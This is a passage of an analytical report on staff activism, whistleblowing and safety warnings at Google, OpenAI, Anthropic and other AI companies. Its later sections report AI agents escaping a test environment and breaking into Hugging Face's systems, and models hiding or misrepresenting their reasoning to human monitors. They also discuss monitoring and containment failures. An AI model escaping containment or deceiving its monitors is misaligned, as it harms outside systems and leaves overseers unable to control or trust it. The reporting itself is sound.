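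Only existing union members voted, although some press reports treated the vote as a decision by the whole workforce to unionise. Google told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which can be true even though the members voted. If there were 200 members and all of them voted, 98% would be 196 people, or about a sixth of the 1,200 staff the union hopes to represent.

Google rejected the request on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise the union (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). By 1 December a ballot of the London staff was approaching, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), an article sympathetic to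 the union. The union will win if more people vote yes than no. A new law has also led Google to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

Winning union recognition might not give Google UK staff a say over military contracts. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite asks only to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and management argues that the law gives the union no right to negotiate over which contracts the company accepts. A recognised union could still press for a right of refusal, but anything beyond those three subjects would require Google's agreement. Recognition would also give staff an organisation that continues after a petition closes.

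One employee did win a promise of change on a different matter. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had earlier used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement. When she left, she published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. The military contracts remained in place, but after the publicity the company said it would change the clause. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) partly credits her for this reversal.

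### Campaigns at Google, Microsoft and Amazon compared

The table shows how far these and five other campaigns got on the scale of response, concession, lasting change and reduced harm. None is listed as having reduced harm, because nobody has shown how much harm any of them prevented.

| Campaign | Demand | Numbers and tactic | Company's response | Two years later | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
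| Google, Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and ban warfare technology | About 4,000 signed; about a dozen resigned | Let the contract lapse and published principles | Both in force | Lasting change |
| Google walkout, 2018 | End forced arbitration and add a worker to the board, among others | About 20,000 walked out | Ended forced arbitration but refused the board seat | In force | Lasting change, in part |
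| Amazon, climate, 2019 | Zero emissions by 2030 and no oil industry contracts | Over 8,700 signed; thousands walked out | Pledged net zero by 2040 | In force | Lasting change, in part |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Cancel a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens held sit-ins | Dismissed about 50 people | Contract still running | Response |
| Microsoft, Israel, 2025 | End Israeli military contracts | Petitions, disrupted events and sit-ins | Cut off some services to one unit | Due September 2027 | Concession |
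| Amazon, AI, 2025 | Clean energy for AI, a say for staff, and no AI for violence or surveillance | Over 1,000 signed | Defended its existing climate plans | Due November 2027 | Response |
| OpenAI and Google, Pentagon terms, 2026 | Refuse the terms Anthropic refused | Nearly 900 signed; Kalinowski resigned | OpenAI signed, then agreed to renegotiate parts; Google signed later | Due 2028 | Concession at OpenAI |
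| Google, classified work, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 signed at first | Signed and defended the agreement | Due 2028 | Response |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Recognition, a right of refusal and an ethics body | Union members voted 98% in favour | Declined, then entered talks | Due 2028 | Response |

The walkout began after the New York Times reported that Google had paid a senior executive $90 million to leave despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company found credible. The executive denied the accusation. Within a week of the walkout, Google stopped forcing employees to take sexual harassment claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it ended forced arbitration for all its employees' disputes the following March. Facebook soon dropped the practice for harassment claims too. Two of the organisers later said Google had retaliated against them, which it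 denied.

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. According to Breese, it bars both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government entities, so satisfying the protesters would have meant breaking the contract. Google says the work isn't directed at sensitive military tasks, while Biddle reports that Israel's military and arms makers receive its AI tools. After the 2024 sit-ins, Google said the people it dismissed had disrupted colleagues' work, but campaigners said some had only been watching.

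Microsoft's concession probably owed more to journalists than to employees. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had already been protesting for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. Seven weeks after the story, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services, and its president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian. Most of Microsoft's other work with the Israeli military continued. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, where the surveillance could continue.

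Jeff Bezos announced Amazon's climate pledge in September 2019, the day before a planned employee walkout. The pledge gave employees less than they had asked for, but the timing suggests that they influenced it. Amazon's reported emissions then rose by about 40% in two years as the business grew. They might have risen faster without the pledge, so its effect on harm is uncertain even in this well-measured case. Amazon dismissed two of the organisers in 2020 and later settled a labour board case over the dismissals.

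### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

The size of the contract doesn't explain the difference. Google put Maven's value at $9 million, though internal emails mentioned hopes of $250 million a year. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies, including Google and Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Both contracts were tiny beside Alphabet's annual revenue of around $400 billion. But refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google lost a small contract and some goodwill. By April 2026 it had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor.

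By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms, so an engineer who left Google in protest had fewer places to go. A former Google engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the position of staff across the industry, and that Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Secrecy around the classified work also helped Google, because reporters and employees had little to examine before the agreement was final.

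All these conditions changed between the two campaigns, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. The shorter cases suggest that it also matters whether meeting a demand would lose the company business. Arbitration and lifelong gagging clauses were the companies' own employment rules, which managers could change without losing a customer. Ending a contract meant losing income, and a rival could take the work. The three lasting changes in the table all began in 2018 or 2019, which fits the view that companies later learned to resist, but only one of the later campaigns is old enough to have passed the two-year mark.

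### Should elected governments decide?

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons still don't want engineers to control military policy. Voters can remove a government that fights badly or unjustly, but not a software team. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to accountable officials, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is dangerous even if it intends no sabotage. The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks. Officials may also know things about an enemy from intelligence that engineers will never see.

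Petitions have a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, even inside a company. More than 99% of Google's employees didn't sign the 2026 letter. Some hadn't heard of it and others may have been afraid, but many probably had no objection to military work.

However, the Pentagon found several other willing suppliers after Anthropic refused. If one lab had a vital system that nobody else could match, lawmakers could debate whether to compel the lab to supply it, which would be more democratic than letting one official punish a company for declining a contract term.

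The "any lawful use" standard also has less democratic authority than it appears to. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles, which amounts to mass surveillance. Congress wrote the main surveillance laws before such AI existed and hasn't clearly decided to allow this. A company that excludes the practice from its contract therefore isn't overruling voters, though it should also ask Congress to settle the question, as Turner says Google could have done.

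The argument from democracy applies even less well to foreign customers. Google's American and British employees have no vote in Israel, and neither do most of the Palestinians under Israeli military surveillance. An engineer who refuses to work on Nimbus may be right or wrong about the war, but isn't defying a government he or she helped elect.

Refusal is easier to defend when it is open, because limits in a contract let the military decide in advance whether to accept them or find another supplier, which a hidden change to a model does not. Huamani reports that the appeals court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing military tasks.

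## Safety warnings, resignations and dismissals at AI labs

In the campaigns over military contracts, large groups of employees objected to a customer. Warnings about the safety of AI itself have more often come from one person or a handful who know something outsiders don't. They can have a large effect, but a company can dismiss them without losing much of its workforce.

### Timnit Gebru and Frances Haugen

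In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research team on ethical AI, wrote a paper with several others on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They argued that these models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudices from their training text and produced fluent sentences without understanding them. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and said she would arrange a date to leave if she didn't get one. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

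More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest letter. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Pichai apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, and Google promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures. But Gebru didn't return, and two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of the technology, and Google's objections probably brought it more readers.

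Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the SEC. In one internal study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the Journal had picked out the worst findings and that teenagers more often found Instagram helpful.

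Within two weeks of the first stories, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Two years later, it still hadn't launched one. Congress held hearings but passed no law in response. In October 2023, dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users. Haugen's documents mattered more than her opinions because lawmakers and journalists could read Facebook's own research instead of relying on her word.

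### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which employees normally own outright. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional events at which they could sell their shares.

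Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman apologised soon after the story appeared. He said that he hadn't known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published documents signed by Altman that gave the company the power to do so. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI promised not to take back vested equity and released most former employees from the agreement.

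The change had lasted two years by May 2026, and there is no sign that OpenAI has restored the old terms. It is the clearest lasting change that staff have helped to win at a frontier lab. As with Google's arbitration rule, the company could give way without losing customers. The old terms would also have worried recruits, whom OpenAI badly needed.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

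In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They asked AI companies to:

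- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier lab has publicly accepted all four requests. California's SB 53 later gave the signatories more on anonymous reporting than their employers had, by requiring large developers to provide anonymous internal channels.

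A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC. They had filed a complaint alleging that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The Washington Post had just reported that OpenAI rushed safety tests of a new model, GPT-4 Omni, to meet a May launch date. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

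Five senators led by Brian Schatz demanded answers from OpenAI about both matters (Whistleblowers Blog, *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*). They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether it did the same for its own staff (Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). The SEC has announced no action over the complaint, but Senator Grassley, who wrote to OpenAI that August, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nine months later. The complaint seems to have influenced the proposed law more than it influenced the SEC.

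### Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In 2026, two OpenAI employees again raised the problem of hurried testing, emailing top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. New York Times reporters saw the messages, and The Straits Times carried their story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

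Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees told the reporters that OpenAI added no security measures, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Staff also said that Brockman and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily safety decisions and that Altman wasn't closely involved, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

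Better monitoring might have helped. Constantin reports that in late October OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the breach, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, but it is weaker evidence than a real test because OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what had gone wrong. One replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise in an ordinary week.

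News coverage also favors warnings that were followed by trouble. If executives at a lab receive 50 warnings a year and serious trouble follows two of them, newspapers will report those two, and the executives will look negligent even if nobody could have acted on all 50. In this case, though, the employees had named the weakness that mattered, and the executives reportedly answered by talking about the launch date rather than whether the employees were wrong.

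OpenAI had answered questions from Representative Greg Casar about the breach on 31 August. Twenty House Democrats later complained that its reply left out the warnings, which lawmakers learned about only because the emails reached reporters.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement, which later had 1,171 signatories, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

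The statement had support from company leaders, which made it very different from a protest. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories wanted slowing down to be an option later, but Stan stresses that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

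Some 394 OpenAI employees signed, about a tenth of the company's 2025 workforce. That is twice the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven letter, but signing was much safer for OpenAI employees because senior executives had signed too. The number shows that concern was widespread, but it is a poor measure of how many employees would oppose their managers.

Asking the government for help makes sense if competition is the problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that nobody in the race was willing to stop alone. But such a request can also let a company postpone its own duty until governments act. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, demanded more of employers than the statement did. He wanted the labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the US government.

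### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

Stanciuc explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure around it, rather than fake, and thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared it would have to if the race continued. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

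Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up equity that would have begun to vest after six. He criticised OpenAI just as harshly as Anthropic, although he still owned equity in OpenAI and might have gained from hurting its competitor.

Unlike Haugen, he published no documents and revealed no specific misconduct. His main factual claim was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and his colleagues confirmed within days that they believed this. Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

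Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), quotes this reply and points out that Amodei also planned to keep building. The two men mostly agreed about the danger and disagreed about what to do. Amodei's agreement made the warning more credible, but it may also have taken some of the pressure off Anthropic, since it is hard to campaign against a chief executive who agrees with you.

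On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). He also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Outside experts responded with a list of conditions in a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*). Evaluators who can't see what they need might make a lab look safer without making it safer.

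### The reaction in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of Coxon's posts. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists several proposals:

- Representative Ted Lieu pushed his existing bill, with Republican support, to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which they introduced later that month.
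- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with the Senate Republican leader and a senior Democrat on a bill about catastrophic risks. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the reaction was broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff and included lawmakers who seldom join these debates.

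Solender reports that the House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and that its Republican leaders, who control the timetable, gave no sign of planning a broad AI law. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

Congress had also begun to act before Coxon spoke. In August, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other members wrote to OpenAI about the breach (Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). On 2 September, six days before the resignation, Casar called the company's answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs (Casar, 2026). The Next Web counted five letters from members of the two chambers that summer, but no hearing, subpoena or new rule.

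### David Robinson and the three dismissals at OpenAI

The New York Times published its story about the ignored warnings on September 29. The same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Then David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, announced that he had quit.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Robinson's essay in The Atlantic. Robinson thought OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", a method that no longer works when a single error could be disastrous. He argued that AI labs should copy nuclear plants, which plan slowly and use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. He described his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its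 tests, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to human monitors. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement used.

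**The researchers' account.** Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies and published the letter on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they followed the company's rules at the time. They say that policies for the unprecedented investigation were still changing while it was under way, that close contact with METR was part of Korbak's job, and that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny giving the press a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the story undermined their work.

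OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and Balesni described on X the reasons the company gave for firing them. Korbak said it cited how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said it told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his view that the stated reasons were a pretext.

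OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it needed "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told NPR, in a story WNYC carries, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

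According to later reporting, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they make it impossible to check afterwards what someone shared, so it is hard for the researchers to prove their innocence or for OpenAI to prove that they leaked anything.

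The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in people who caused it less trouble. Comparing their treatment with that of other staff who used disappearing messages or opened the wrong email would help, but OpenAI has published nothing on this. The timing doesn't settle much either, because OpenAI had good reason to fear both leaks and critics when it dismissed them, less than three weeks after Altman promised evaluators more access.

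Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other researchers cautious. An employee who sees a colleague lose a job over contact with METR, and can't find out what the colleague did wrong, may stop calling METR. Few whistleblower laws cover talking to outside evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce the problem, and the three asked OpenAI to write some.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for similar reasons. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI has not published an answer.

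One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

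On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models were hard to contain in tests and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders expected to find a fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew the risks feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

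These people were not a random sample, and even if all of them worked at the two companies, they would be roughly 0.3% of a combined staff of more than 9,000. Their claim about "many employees" is therefore an impression of colleagues' opinions, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm it. Their reports about how the models behave in tests deserve more weight, because a few people with direct access can know far more about this than thousands without it.

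One option under debate was to keep the best models for internal use. That would give up revenue from customers without removing the danger, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security and might hold back again even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

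### What the warnings changed

The table scores the outcomes on the same four-step scale used for the campaigns over military contracts. As with those campaigns, nobody has shown that any of these outcomes reduced harm.

| Outcome | What employees did | Other likely causes | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign, and former staff talked to reporters | Press coverage, competition for recruits | Lasting change |
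| Companies answered the "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Thirteen people signed | None needed | Response |
| OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, 2026 | Two employees had asked for better monitoring | The breach and failed safety tests | Concession, probably due mostly to the incidents |
| Anthropic delayed a pretraining run, 2026 | Staff had voiced concern about safety | Security problems at several labs | Concession, with an unclear cause |
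| Anthropic and OpenAI promised access for evaluators, 2026 | Coxon resigned and colleagues backed him | The breach, pressure from Congress and outside experts | Concession, which OpenAI has only partly carried out |
| OpenAI reaffirmed its openness after the dismissals, 2026 | The three researchers published a letter | Press coverage | Response |
| Members of Congress introduced bills, 2025 and 2026 | Whistleblowers and Coxon warned the public | The incidents and earlier proposals | Response from lawmakers, but no federal law |

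The order of events helps separate the effect of employees from that of the incidents. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests in the summer, when they disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission. Coxon had not yet resigned, so his departure can't explain those pauses. Private warnings at OpenAI had come earlier, but the two employees saw no change as a result, and the company acted after the damage became public.

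OpenAI's broader pause covered training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. It came after Coxon's resignation but also after the failed safety tests. OpenAI still released a successor to the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Coxon's resignation can more plausibly be credited with the evaluators' access. Amodei promised the access four days after the resignation, and it partly answers the complaint that private companies were deciding alone. But a plan to give outsiders permanent access probably takes longer than four days to prepare. The resignation may have affected when Anthropic announced the plan, and how quickly OpenAI followed, more than whether it happened.

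Leike's resignation in 2024 offers a rough comparison. He was far more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint, but paddo calculates that Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views, 169 million against about 6 million. Between the two resignations, AI had become much more capable and AI agents had broken into real companies. Some of Coxon's colleagues also publicly agreed with him while still employed. The break-ins seem to have made people ready to listen to a warning they had largely ignored before. According to WNYC, they had also helped persuade Coxon to leave, so the break-ins and the employee pressure were not fully separate.

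### Are the warnings alarmist or good for business?

Some critics don't believe the warnings. A senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker has a point, since Hubinger's figure of 10% is a personal judgement. After Amodei's call to slow down, the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called him "the most annoying CEO in the country", which is an insult rather than an argument.

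Others suspect a commercial motive. As Fortune notes, sceptics think AI companies talk about the danger partly to make their products seem all-powerful. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was two months from selling shares to the public. He also wanted the US government to exempt AI companies from competition law so that they could coordinate. If every company had to slow down together, the leading companies would stay ahead and spend less on competing.

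This is a reasonable suspicion about executives, but it explains the employees' behaviour less well. Coxon, who had given up his shares, said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The people who talked to Axios did so anonymously. The two OpenAI employees wrote private emails to their own bosses long before the breach drew wide attention to the subject, so they were probably not trying to advertise a product.

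Sincere people can be mistaken, and predictions of extinction are very hard to judge. The warning in the emails was about whether OpenAI was watching its models closely enough during tests, a more modest concern that executives could have checked that week.
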